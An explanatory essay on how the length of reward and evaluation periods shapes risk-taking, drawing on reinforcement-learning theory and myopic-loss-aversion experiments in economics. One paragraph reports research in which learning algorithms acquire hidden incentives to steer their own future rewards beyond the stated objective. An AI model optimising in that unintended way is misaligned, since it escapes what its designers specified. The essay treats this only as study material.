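# How the length of reward and evaluation periods affects the risks agents take

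## What is an accounting period, and when should its length not matter?

An accounting period is the stretch of time over which an agent's results are added up to reward, penalise or judge it. The period might be one move, a trading day, a whole game or a thirty-year career, and the agent might be a person, a company or a program that learns from reward. Changing the period's length sometimes changes which risks the agent takes, but not always.

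Suppose an agent can pay 10 now to gain 1 at each later step. If H later steps count, the total is H − 10, so paying is worthwhile only when H is more than 10. If H is 19, the agent finishes 9 ahead, compared with 0 if it keeps its money. But the running total starts at −10 and only reaches zero with the tenth gain, so anyone who checks before then sees a loss.

The results of the same twenty steps can be totaled over periods of different lengths. Recorded one step at a time, they are −10 followed by nineteen 1s. The totals are −6, 5, 5 and 5 for periods of five steps, −1 and 10 for periods of ten, and 9 for a single period of twenty.

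The usual vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sets out the basic terms. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some point onwards, in which later rewards may be shrunk by a discount factor between 0 and 1. An episode is a run that ends before a new one starts afresh, while a continuing task has no last step. In the example, the state records whether the agent has paid and how many steps remain, and "pay at the start" and "never pay" are two policies. The standard goal is the highest expected return, which makes the agent risk-neutral, meaning that the spread of possible totals doesn't affect its choice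 of policy.

### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, describe a young investor saving for a retirement thirty years away who feels her gains and losses every quarter, when she opens a letter from her mutual fund. They call the three months her evaluation period and warn against confusing it with her planning horizon of thirty years.

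In this story, she learns the result from the letter and judges it at the same moment, but the two can happen at different times. A salesman might see his figures every day and get a bonus on the year's total, in which case his reporting interval is a day and his accounting period is a year. His horizon, which is different from both, is how far ahead results count for him at all. It might run to the end of his contract or career.

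Another relevant length is the time between the agent's chances to change course. If the saver can move her money only in January, most of her letters arrive when she can't act on them. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies this length by making a learner repeat each action for a fixed number of steps. In principle, the repetition reduces performance somewhat, and the paper bounds the loss under certain regularity conditions. In its experiments, deciding less often could still improve results when the learner had few samples.

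For the agent that pays 10, this last length determines whether the bad early readings can do any harm. If the payment is irrevocable, the readings come too late to affect it, but they might do harm if the agent can sell out after the third one.

### Two meanings of "myopic"

Economists and machine-learning researchers use "myopic" to mean different things. Benartzi and Thaler use it to describe judging results often. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define myopic optimisation as training an agent only on the reward of its next action, ignoring the future, which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0.

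The retirement saver is myopic only in the economists' sense. She evaluates her savings every quarter, but she still cares about money she won't touch for thirty years. The opposite case is a manager whose pay depends on a single evaluation of profit over a three-year contract, and who doesn't care what happens to the firm afterwards.

A short planning horizon and a short evaluation period sometimes produce the same behaviour, which is probably why people confuse them. Benartzi and Thaler compare a Mr X, who invests each January for a holiday the following Christmas, with a Ms Y, who invests for a distant retirement but evaluates her portfolio once a year. In their model, the two choose roughly the same portfolio. This result depends on each year's investment being a separate choice. The payment of 10 is different because it buys gains in later periods. An agent that scored each step separately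 and weighted losses two and a half times as heavily as gains would score the payment as −25, but would still pay if 26 later gains counted towards its decision. An agent trained only on its next reward would refuse however many gains followed.

Short-sighted training can still produce far-sighted behavior. Farquhar and colleagues add to the immediate reward an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If an action loses 10 now but the overseer expects it to bring nineteen later gains of 1, it scores −10 + 19 = 9 immediately, and the agent learns to take it. The overseer must make this estimate without looking at how the action turned out.

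Training can also produce far-sighted behaviour by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a test in which "defecting" always raises the current reward and lowers the next one. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should always defect, but some learning algorithms cooperate with their future selves anyway. One algorithm tested is population-based training, in which an outer loop adjusts learners' settings according to their reward at the end of an interval. Such a loop can favour a learner whose earlier actions put it in a better position, even though the stated objective gives no credit for this.

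### The neutral case

Now suppose that the agent is risk-neutral, that rewards simply add, that nothing discounts them, and that the number of steps is fixed at T. Cut the T steps into m blocks in any way at all, and write S₁, …, Sₘ for the block totals. Each reward falls in exactly one block, so on every possible run

S₁ + … + Sₘ = r₁ + … + r_T.

Take expectations under some policy π:

E_π[S₁] + … + E_π[Sₘ] = E_π[r₁] + … + E_π[r_T].

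This step holds even if the rewards are not independent, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. The right-hand side does not depend on how the steps are divided into blocks. Dividing them differently therefore leaves every policy's score unchanged, and whichever policy was best is still best.

It assumes that the agent has the same policies to choose from under either accounting period. If the agent acts on its reports, say by dropping a project when the figures turn bad, fewer reports give it less to react to, and the best available policy may get worse.

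Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove more generally that two decision processes have the same optimal policies if they differ only in how they hand out reward and each policy has the same expected return from the start in both. Reward can therefore move from the step that earned it to the end of the episode, or back again, without changing which policies are optimal. Their example is a watch repairer who knows what a watch will sell for and must decide whether repairing it is profitable. The repairer pays for the repair now and for delivery later. Adding the average delivery cost to the repair bill straight away leaves the right decision unchanged.

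According to *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (Fallucchi and Kaufmann, 2021), making two choices separately is guaranteed to produce the same outcome as considering them together only when the money value of the whole equals the sum of the money values of its parts. Over several goods or several periods, this requires linear utility. For gambles over wealth, it also allows constant absolute risk aversion, a dislike of risk that stays the same however rich the person is. So risk neutrality is sufficient but not necessary for grouping not to matter, at least when the gambles in different blocks are independent of one another.

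Real people fail this test quite easily. Fallucchi and Kaufmann offered online workers identical totals of work and pay under different descriptions. In one scenario, workers wanted $2.07 on average to do 15 extra decoding tasks on top of 15 compulsory ones. They wanted $2.88 when the same offer was described as a choice between 30 tasks and 15. They could have seen that the offers matched by adding 15 to 15 and a couple of dollar amounts. The experiment concerns tedium rather than risk, but it cleanly measures how grouping alone changes a choice.

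### Where the length starts to matter

Block length starts to matter as soon as the judge does anything with the block totals other than add them up. Suppose every block that ends below zero incurs a fine of 10. If all twenty steps form a single block, an agent that pays still nets 9. With blocks of one, five or ten steps, exactly one block ends below zero, so the fine reduces the agent's total from 9 to −1 and it does better not to pay. Loss aversion has a similar effect because it weights losses more heavily than gains.

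A non-linear judgement can also push an agent towards gambling. Suppose a block passes if its total reaches 3, and the agent can take a sure 2 or toss a coin for 4 or −4. An agent starting from 0 can pass only by tossing the coin, even though the toss is worth 0 on average. If the agent has already earned 1 in that block, the sure 2 is enough to pass, and tossing the coin adds a needless risk of failing. The best action therefore depends on what happened earlier in the block. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes the same complication for an agent that maximises its chance of a thumbs-up. Because that chance is a non-linear function of the total, the optimal policy may have to take history into account.

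A different problem arises when the agent maximises the reward in each block and ignores later blocks, because the accounting period then becomes its horizon. Paying gives a total of −6 over a block of five steps and −1 over a block of ten, so the agent does not pay in either case. It pays only when the block covers all twenty steps.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) gives a small example in which a taxi must fetch a passenger and deliver them. Each step carries a penalty of 1, with a small extra penalty for turning that doubles when the passenger is aboard. If the objective cuts off all later value at pickup, the taxi takes the route to the passenger with the lowest penalty, but then has to make more left turns and finishes with a total of −8. If a tenth of the later value still counts, the taxi approaches from a better direction and finishes with −7.7.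 In a third version, the cutoff applies whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, and the taxi stays around that point indefinitely instead of delivering the passenger.

Discounting makes the length of the accounting period matter because a reward's value then depends on when it is recorded. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the payment and its nineteen gains are worth about −2.2 if each is recorded when it happens. If the net 9 is instead recorded on the last step, the value is about +1.2. The project is the same, but the initial loss is discounted much more heavily because it is recorded later.

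Period length also matters when a limit applies to each period separately. A rule that no period may lose more than 5 forbids the payment when periods are one step long (a loss of 10) or five steps long (a loss of 6), but permits it when they are ten steps long (a loss of 1). This is true even if the agent is risk-neutral, because the rule restricts which policies the agent can choose without changing the value of any policy.

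### What late reports hide from a learner

When every condition for neutrality holds, the reporting interval doesn't change which policy is best, but it can still affect how hard that policy is to find. A learner that is told only that twenty steps earned a total reward of 9 has to work out which of its actions were responsible.

The effect of less frequent feedback on learning depends on what the feedback contains. Du and colleagues divide each episode into m equal segments and give feedback only at the end of each. The goal is always to maximize the episode's expected total reward, so changing m changes only the feedback the agent learns from. They measure regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. When the feedback is the sum of the segment's rewards, m has almost no effect on regret. The gain from having more observations is offset by each one covering a shorter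 stretch and so revealing less about the episode's total.

Segment length matters more when the feedback on each segment is only a thumbs up or down. The bound on regret then contains the factor exp(Lr/2m), where L is the length of the episode, r is the largest possible reward per step, and m is the number of segments. Du and colleagues ran simulations with L = 100 and r = 0.5, which makes the factor about 3.5 for twenty segments and about 72 billion for one. Regret in these simulations rose steeply as the number of segments fell. A long segment can build up a total reward so large, positive or negative, that the verdict is nearly always the same and so carries little information. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth.

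Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, find the same contrast in problems with very many states, where the learner describes each state and action by a list of features. They also let the learner choose where to divide each episode into segments. By their bounds, this choice helps little, and segments of equal length do best.

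Learning from summed rewards can sometimes take far more data than learning from the reward at each step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem, whose dynamics the learner already knows, in which learning from the total takes a number of samples exponential in the number of features. With a reward for each step, a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of features is enough. The result seems to differ from the segment results because the rewards in this problem are not linear, whereas a sum of linear rewards is easy to separate into its parts.

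By contrast, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that totals can be nearly as good as per-step rewards for a learner working from a fixed set of past data. The learner fits a per-step reward model to the totals and passes its estimates to an ordinary algorithm. This increases the amount of data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the episode. But the data must already cover the states and actions that the candidate policies would reach. A learner that has to gather its own data has no such guarantee, and totals alone may give it little guidance on what to explore.

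Some of the difficulty comes from the algorithm rather than from missing information. Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate of future reward using the estimate at the next step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates this method needs to remove its bias grows exponentially with the delay in reward. They propose predicting the episode's return from everything that happened in it, then crediting each step with its contribution to the prediction. Redistributing reward this way doesn't change which policies are optimal, even if the credit is divided poorly, and dividing it well makes learning much faster.

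## Why would judging results more often make an agent avoid risk?

An agent may take fewer risks when it judges its results more often, even if it knows all the odds in advance. Such an agent doesn't have the problem of a learner that sees only total rewards and may not know which of its actions produced them. The usual explanation for the agent's caution starts with a bet offered over lunch.

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a coin toss in which each would win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused, saying that he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but he was willing to take a hundred such tosses. Over a hundred tosses he would win $5,000 on average, and he would lose money only if he called 33 or fewer correctly, which has a less than 1 in 2,000 chance of happening.

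Samuelson replied that the largest possible loss had also grown, from $100 to $10,000, and that the chance of coming out ahead is a poor guide by itself. Someone who considered only that chance would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million.

### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson proved that his colleague's two answers are inconsistent if the agent maximises the expected utility of its wealth, the bets are independent, and the agent would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring it to. For a hundred tosses, those levels range from $10,000 below its present wealth to $20,000 above. Under these conditions, the agent should refuse every finite series of these bets.

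The proof works backwards from the last bet. Write U for utility, w for present wealth and X₁, …, Xₙ for the results of the bets. Whatever the first n − 1 bets bring, the agent is then at a level of wealth where one more bet lowers its expected utility, so

E[U(w + X₁ + … + Xₙ)] < E[U(w + X₁ + … + Xₙ₋₁)].

The same argument applies to each earlier bet in turn, until only U(w) is left. Taking no bets is therefore better than taking n.

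Refusing Samuelson's toss at every level of wealth is a very demanding condition. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion meets it if it refuses the toss at any one level, but then it will also refuse to stake $145 on a coin toss, however large the prize. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the colleague probably didn't meet the condition. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might be worth taking if single tosses became acceptable at higher incomes.

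Later papers disagree about how much this exception matters. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, gave general conditions under which someone who refuses one good bet will accept enough of them together. But Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, points out that these conditions don't cover the most common assumption in economics, that people mind a given bet less as they get richer. Whelan proves that such people need more wealth to accept a longer series of small bets. Numerical examples with larger bets show the same pattern. With one standard utility function, a person needs wealth of $401 to accept Samuelson's toss once and $1,103 to accept eleven tosses. Someone with $410 would take one toss but refuse two, the reverse of what the colleague wanted.

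Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses at $2 against $1. This would divide the original risk instead of adding to it, because the most he could lose would still be $100. Changing the accounting period changes only when the agent adds up its results, while the number of tosses and the stakes stay the same.

### Loss aversion and a zero that moves

Benartzi and Thaler took the colleague's own reason seriously. Suppose that he values a gain of x at x and a loss of x at −λx, where λ measures his loss aversion, and that λ is 2.5. One toss is then worth

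½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25,

so he refuses it. If he judges two tosses separately they are worth −50. If he looks only at their total, he has a quarter chance of winning 400, a half chance of winning 100 and a quarter chance of losing 200, which is worth

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25.

He therefore accepts two tosses as long as he doesn't have to watch them one at a time.

Samuelson's theorem does not apply to this agent because it would not refuse the toss at every running total. When it counts two tosses together, it starts the second either 200 up or 100 down, and either way the second toss adds 50 to its expected value. It refuses a final toss only when its running total is within about 33 of zero. An agent that judges every toss separately starts each one at exactly zero, where losses begin to weigh more than gains, so it refuses each one.

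Benartzi and Thaler used this idea to explain the equity premium puzzle. Since 1926, American shares had returned about 7% a year after inflation, and treasury bills less than 1%. Ordinary risk aversion could explain so large a gap only if investors were implausibly cautious, valuing a coin toss between $50,000 and $100,000 of consumption no more than a certain $51,209.

A long horizon alone doesn't solve the puzzle. In the standard models, an investor with a common kind of utility function should keep the same share of their money in stocks at 35 as at 64 if returns follow a random walk. A loss-averse investor is different because their choice depends on how often a period ends in a loss. If stocks return 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, the chance of a loss is about 45% over a month, 34% over a year and 10% over ten years, assuming normally distributed returns and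 no compounding.

Benartzi and Thaler asked how often an investor would have to evaluate a portfolio to find shares and bonds equally attractive. They took the investor's preferences from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, which puts loss aversion (λ) at 2.25. They then drew 10,000 samples of returns for each evaluation period from monthly records for 1926 to 1990. The break-even period was roughly a year, and 11 to 12 months in the comparison they trusted most. Loss aversion accounted for most of this result, since the break-even period was still 8 months without the theory's other features.

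This is inferred from prices, since nobody observed how often investors evaluated their portfolios. Benartzi and Thaler found a year plausible because people file taxes and receive their fullest reports annually. They also calculated that an investor who evaluates annually would put about half of a portfolio in shares, close to what many members of a large American university pension plan did. If investors evaluated less often, they would accept a smaller premium for holding shares. In the model, the premium falls from 6.5 percentage points a year with annual evaluation to 4.65 with evaluation every two years, and to 1.4 with evaluation every twenty.

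Institutions hold many shares, and they may have short evaluation periods for different reasons than individual savers. A pension fund can last as long as the company, but its manager expects to change jobs and has to report results before then. Many universities spend a fixed percentage of their endowment's average value over the last five years or less, so a long fall in the market forces them to cut programmes. The university has to act on results over this short period, whereas a person saving for retirement could leave their statements unopened.

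### Which agents change their minds

Much of the experimental work uses a lottery that Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters introduced in 1997. Each round, the agent stakes some money, with a 1/3 chance of winning 250% of it and a 2/3 chance of losing it all. On a stake of 100, the average gain is about 17.

An agent with the simple rule above accepts a gamble when the gains, weighted by their probabilities, exceed λ times the losses weighted in the same way. For one round the two sides are 250/3 and λ × 200/3, so the agent accepts if λ is below 1.25. Over three rounds at 100 each, the possible totals are:

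| Wins in three rounds | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −300 | 8/27 |
| 1 | +50 | 12/27 |
| 2 | +400 | 6/27 |
| 3 | +750 | 1/27 |

The weighted gains come to 3,750/27 and the weighted losses to 2,400/27. The agent accepts if λ is below 3,750/2,400, or about 1.56.

Only agents with λ between 1.25 and 1.56 change their choice when they count three rounds together. Agents with a lower λ, including risk-neutral agents (λ = 1), accept either way, while those with a higher λ refuse either way. Anyone with Kahneman and Tversky's λ of 2.25 would refuse even if all nine rounds of the original experiment counted as one. Samuelson's toss has a wider range, from 2 to 3, because agents accept one toss if λ is below 2 and two tosses together if λ is below 3. A test may therefore find no effect of the accounting period because its lottery was wrong for its subjects. This applies to people and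 to language models, whose loss aversion also has to be measured.

The simple rule also predicts that an agent will stake either everything or nothing, because doubling the stake doubles the gamble's value. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) calculate in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* that, with λ at 1.6, an agent following the full version of prospect theory rejects one round but accepts three, whereas one following the simple rule rejects both. With λ at 2.25, an agent following the full theory also rejects both, but still prefers three rounds to one.

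An agent that isn't loss-averse but dislikes being likely to lose might also prefer the total, because the chance of ending with a loss falls from 67% in one round to 30% over three. *Why does myopia decrease the willingness to invest?* (Zeisberger, Langer and Weber, 2012) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The results favoured loss aversion.

### Why adding up cannot hurt under the simple rule

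Under the simple rule, merging two accounting periods never makes a given series of results look worse. The value function can be written v(x) = min(x, λx), with λ at least 1. It is concave, so the value of an average is at least the average of the values:

v((a + b)/2) ≥ (v(a) + v(b))/2.

It also scales proportionally, so that v(2x) = 2v(x). Doubling both sides therefore gives

v(a + b) ≥ v(a) + v(b).

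This holds for every pair of results a and b, so it also holds on average, even if the results depend on each other.

Merging two periods raises their total value only when a gain in one cancels some or all of a loss in the other. It then adds (λ − 1) times the smaller of the two amounts. In Samuelson's two tosses, a gain cancels a loss of 100 with probability ½, so merging adds ½ × 1.5 × 100 = 75, which raises the value from −50 to +25.

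Longer periods move this agent towards risk neutrality but never past it. Since v(x) is never more than x, a gamble is never worth more to the agent than the gamble's expected total. The agent will therefore refuse a gamble that loses money on average, however long the period.

The inequality holds only when the longer periods are made by merging whole shorter ones. Suppose that four steps bring +1, −1, −1 and +1. If they are split into two periods of two steps, each period totals zero. If they are split into one step and then three, the totals are +1 and −1, which a loss-averse agent likes less. Moving a boundary can therefore make the same results look worse to the agent, even when the number of periods stays the same.

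### When frequent judging makes a gamble look better

Two other features of prospect theory can reverse the effect. One is diminishing sensitivity: each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The other is probability weighting: people treat small probabilities as larger than they are. In *Myopic prospect theory vs. myopic loss aversion*, Langer and Weber added both to the account and predicted that, for some patterns of risk, judging results one at a time makes a series of gambles *more* attractive, which their experiments supported.

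To see how diminishing sensitivity does this, take a gamble like a risky loan, with a 95% chance of gaining 9 and a 5% chance of losing 100. Following Kahneman and Tversky's estimates, value a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25x^0.88, and leave the probabilities alone for now. One such loan is worth

0.95 × 9^0.88 − 0.05 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ +0.1.

The agent values two loans at about +0.2 if it judges them separately and about −0.4 if it judges their total, so it makes the loans only in the first case. Both loans pay nine times out of ten, and the agent values a single gain of 18 less than two gains of 9. Adding the results lets a gain on one loan offset a loss on the other, but losses are too rare for this to make up the difference.

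Probability weighting has a similar effect on long shots. In Kahneman and Tversky's formula, a gain with probability p gets the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains. Losses use the same formula with γ at 0.69. A 1% chance of a gain then counts as about 5.5%. Now take a ticket that wins 80 with probability 1% and otherwise loses 1. It loses about 0.19 on average, but the full theory values one ticket at about +0.5. Three tickets judged separately are worth about +1.5, while their total is worth about −0.3. The chance of winning at least once nearly triples, from 1% to about 3%, but its weight only rises from 5.5% to 10%.

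An agent of this kind would keep buying losing tickets if it judged each one separately, but would stop if it judged the combined result of three at a time. Loss aversion alone predicts the opposite. The effect of a shorter period depends on both the shape of the gamble and the agent. The rule that more frequent evaluation reduces risk-taking is least reliable for gambles with rare large losses or rare large wins.

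### Judging choices one at a time

So far the agent has had one kind of gamble to accept or refuse. When it faces several different choices and judges each by itself, it can end up with a combination that is worse whatever its attitude to risk. The classic example comes from Tversky and Kahneman. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, ran it with small amounts of real money, asking people to make both of these choices:

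- A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75% chance of losing £10.

Many people are cautious about gains, so they prefer A, but they will gamble to avoid a sure loss, so they prefer D. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The rejected pair, B and C, is 10p better in every outcome, with a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50.

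In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, 60% of participants chose A and D for small real stakes. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's replication, 28% did, but nobody did when they were shown the four combinations with their totals. In a survey of Americans with hypothetical stakes a hundred times larger, showing the totals reduced the share from 66% to 6%. The effect was weaker in another example from the survey, where about half of respondents chose the worse pair when the choices were separate and 29% still chose it when they saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain why so many still did.

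They also prove that the problem can affect anyone who judges choices separately, prefers more money to less and can put a sure price on every gamble, unless that person has constant absolute risk aversion. The example shows why, because D is B with £10 taken off every outcome. People who choose A and D give up 10p of expected value to avoid the risk in B, then accept the same risk in D, which they could have avoided for nothing. Whenever an agent will pay more to avoid a risk in one range of outcomes than in another, someone can offer it two choices in which it pays the higher price and still keeps the risk.

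Loss aversion alone can make an agent that judges each choice separately end up with a worse combination, even if it has no taste for gambling. Suppose λ is 2.5, so losses count 2.5 times as much as equal gains, and the agent must choose between losing 100 and tossing a coin to win 600 or lose 500. The toss is worth −325 and the sure loss −250, so it takes the sure loss. Separately, it must choose between losing 510 and tossing a coin to lose 1,000 or nothing. The toss is worth −1,250 and the sure loss −1,275, so it takes the toss. Together, these choices lose either 1,100 or 100, with even odds. The opposite choices would have lost 1,010 or gained 90, which is 90 better in the bad case and 190 better in the good one.

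An agent that pays some attention to its total result can still make choices that combine badly. Rabin and Weizsäcker consider an agent that values a mixture of its overall result and its separate results, using the same utility function for both. Unless that function has constant absolute risk aversion, any weight on the separate results, however small, means the agent will pick the worse combination in some pair of choices.

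## Do people take less risk when results are reported more often?

In most short experiments, people take less risk when results are reported more often. People who decide and see results every round typically put about 7 to 17 percentage points less of their money into a favourable gamble than people who do both every three rounds. Researchers disagree about whether the frequency of the reports causes this difference, whether loss aversion explains it, and whether it also appears in investments that last for months.

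### The two original experiments

In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997), Gneezy and Potters gave 84 students new money in each of nine rounds. The students could stake any part of it on the lottery from the previous section, which pays off one time in three. Half chose a stake before every round and saw the result right after it. The other half chose a single stake for the next three rounds and then saw the three results together. On average, the students who decided every three rounds staked 16.9 percentage points more of their money than those who decided every round.

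Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, point out that in this experiment and several later ones the difference appeared in the first round, before anyone had lost anything. The cautious students therefore weren't reacting to a bad result. They seem to have anticipated how single-round losses would feel.

In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*, Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997) had 80 students divide money between a safer fund that behaved like bonds and a riskier one that behaved like shares. The students weren't told the odds and had to learn how each fund performed over 200 rounds, each representing a month. Some made decisions and saw results every month, others once a simulated year or once every five years. By the last fifth of the experiment, students with monthly results held 28.7 percentage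 points less in the riskier fund than students with yearly results, and they earned the least money of any group even though they had the most information.

Thaler and colleagues also raised every payoff until neither fund could lose money, and students took more risk, as loss aversion predicts. This result is better evidence for loss aversion than the effect of timing alone, which could have other causes. But because these students had to work out the odds, their memories and guesses also affected what they chose. The lottery with known odds is easier to interpret, and most later researchers used it.

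### Seeing results or acting on them

Both experiments simultaneously lengthened the reporting interval and the time between chances to change course. A student who decides every three rounds sees results less often and also commits to each decision for longer. The experimenters could not observe the accounting period that students used in their heads. In most versions of the lottery experiment, people who decide every three rounds still see each round's result, together with the other two, so they could judge the rounds separately.

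Bellemare, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Myopic loss aversion*, separated the two changes by adding a third group. They gave each of 135 students 70 euro cents a round to stake on the same lottery. Students in the new group committed to a stake for three rounds but saw each result and had to write it down before the next round.

| Decides | Sees results | Average stake |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | Every round | 59.5% |
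| Every three rounds | Every round | 61.4% |
| Every three rounds | Every three rounds | 71.1% |

Seeing results less often raised the average stake by about 10 points, while committing for longer made almost no difference by itself. Bellemare and colleagues concluded that the whole effect came from how often people saw results.

Their evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.001 suggests. That p-value is for a 13-point difference in the first three rounds between the two groups that committed for three rounds. The calculation seems to treat each student's three stakes as separate observations, although the rules forced them to be equal. If each student is counted once, the difference is about twice its standard error, which is borderline. By the last three rounds, it had shrunk to 6 points.

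By contrast, other experiments mostly suggest that how often people see results matters less than how often they can change their investment. *Does Binding of Feedback Influence Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Langer and Weber, 2003) made a similar comparison with money that carried over from one round to the next. Bellemare and colleagues report that people in that experiment invested more when they committed for longer, while seeing results less often made no significant difference. *Causes, consequences, and cures of myopic loss aversion* (Fellner and Sutter, 2009) found that the freedom to change an investment mattered at least as much as the frequency of reports. *An experimental analysis of myopic loss aversion* (2014) attributed most of the effect to the timing and flexibility of decisions and only a marginal part to reports.

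The most powerful test so far comes from *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2025). Its two studies, both much larger than earlier ones, independently varied how often people received reports and how often they could revise their investments. People took less risk when they could revise their investments more often, but the frequency of reports did not drive the effect. On balance, the evidence now suggests that frequent decisions, rather than frequent reports, reduce risk-taking.

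If reports alone have little effect, quarterly letters may not harm Benartzi and Thaler's retirement saver as long as she can move her money only once a year. Perhaps people judge results over the period their decision covers. Someone who must choose one stake for three rounds has a reason to consider the three rounds together.

### Professional traders

*Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2005) ran the nine-round lottery with 118 people, some students and some traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. The traders were affected even more than the students, although they see gains and losses all day and lose money if they handle them badly. However, the experiment had only about 30 people in each group, and it changed both how often people saw results and how often they made decisions.

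Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, studied currency traders who did not know they were in an experiment. They invited the traders to try a new trading platform and gave each a notional £1 million to invest over ten weekdays. Traders earned £1 of credit on a related platform for every £500 of profit, about £1,010 on average. They could hold cash or buy units in a fund that followed the dollar against the euro. A formula made the fund rise slightly more on each gain than it fell on each loss.

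Some traders saw prices every second and the rest every four hours, but all of them could trade at any time. Over the last fifth of the experiment, the four-hourly group held 36.4% of their portfolio in the fund, compared with 27.4% for the every-second group. The four-hourly group's profits were 53% higher. The effect did not vary significantly with years of market experience.

Larson and colleagues attribute the difference to reports alone, since both groups could trade freely. But infrequent prices may also have reduced how often traders reconsidered their positions, because a trader whose latest price is three hours old has little new information to act on.

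Learning is another possible explanation. The traders did not know the fund's expected return, and a clear difference between the groups emerged only in the last few days. The fund's upward drift may have been easier to notice in four-hourly prices than among thousands of tiny rises and falls. If so, the traders with fewer reports may have invested more because they had a better opinion of the fund, even if both groups disliked losses equally.

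Larson and colleagues also analysed only 151 of the 342 people who registered, leaving out non-professionals and anyone who never logged in or never made a trade. Dropping people who never traded is a problem because how often people saw prices could have influenced whether they traded. The fund rose by an average of 236% in each two-week run, largely because of one exceptional week, whereas past prices had suggested a rise of about 17%. This makes the difference in profits a poor guide to what other investors would gain from fewer reports.

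### A year-long experiment that found nothing

Bank Hapoalim, Israel's largest mutual fund manager, once switched from monthly to quarterly reports on its funds. According to Larson and colleagues, the bank explained that "investors should not be scared by the occasional drop in prices". Beshears and colleagues wanted to know whether such a change would lead clients to take more risk.

Researchers recruited 597 American adults in the summer of 2008 and gave each $325 to divide among four real funds, which held American shares, foreign shares, bonds and money-market assets. A year later, they paid each person whatever their portfolio was worth. Half the participants received a weekly email with a link to their latest return, and the other half received one every six months. Participants earned extra money for opening the links, and most did.

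The email schedule had no detectable effect on how much people invested in shares. People expecting emails every six months initially put 0.03 percentage points less into shares than people expecting weekly ones, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any increase above 3.6 points. The two groups also didn't differ significantly halfway through the year or at its end. Nearly everyone had made their first choice before the market collapsed that September, so the crash can't explain the initial result.

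One possible reason is that the six-monthly group checked more often than every six months. Its members logged in about 18 times on average over the year, compared with 61 times for the weekly group. More importantly, everyone could change their portfolio on any day. If the freedom to revise decisions matters more than reports, varying only the reports should have little effect. But Larson and colleagues also let their traders act freely and did find a difference, so this can't be the full explanation unless something else produced their result.

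Beshears and colleagues also tested the effect of showing participants past returns over longer periods. In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Benartzi and Thaler had found that workers would put 19 to 41 percentage points more of their retirement savings into shares after seeing long-term returns instead of one-year returns. When Beshears and colleagues showed people five-year returns instead of one-year returns, investment in American shares rose by 4.2 points but investment in foreign shares fell by 6.2 points, so the total invested in shares did not change significantly.

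This may be because foreign shares no longer stood out when the graphs showed five-year returns. Their best single year was twice as good as American shares' best, but their best five-year stretch was only 1.2 times as good. A longer period can therefore make one risky investment less attractive by comparison, even if it makes losses rarer for risky investments in general. The two experiments don't match exactly, though, because Benartzi and Thaler's long-term graphs showed simulated thirty-year returns.

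### Does the lottery have to be extreme?

The year-long experiment differed from the nine-round lottery in so many ways that its result was hard to explain. Beshears and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, starting with the original lottery and changing it step by step. They tested two waves of 320 people, with 80 people per version in each wave.

In the original version, people who decided and saw results every three rounds staked 4.8 points more in the first wave, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and 26.9 points more in the second. The combined difference was 15.8 points, close to the result from 1997. The large gap between the waves shows how much the effect can vary by chance in groups of about 40.

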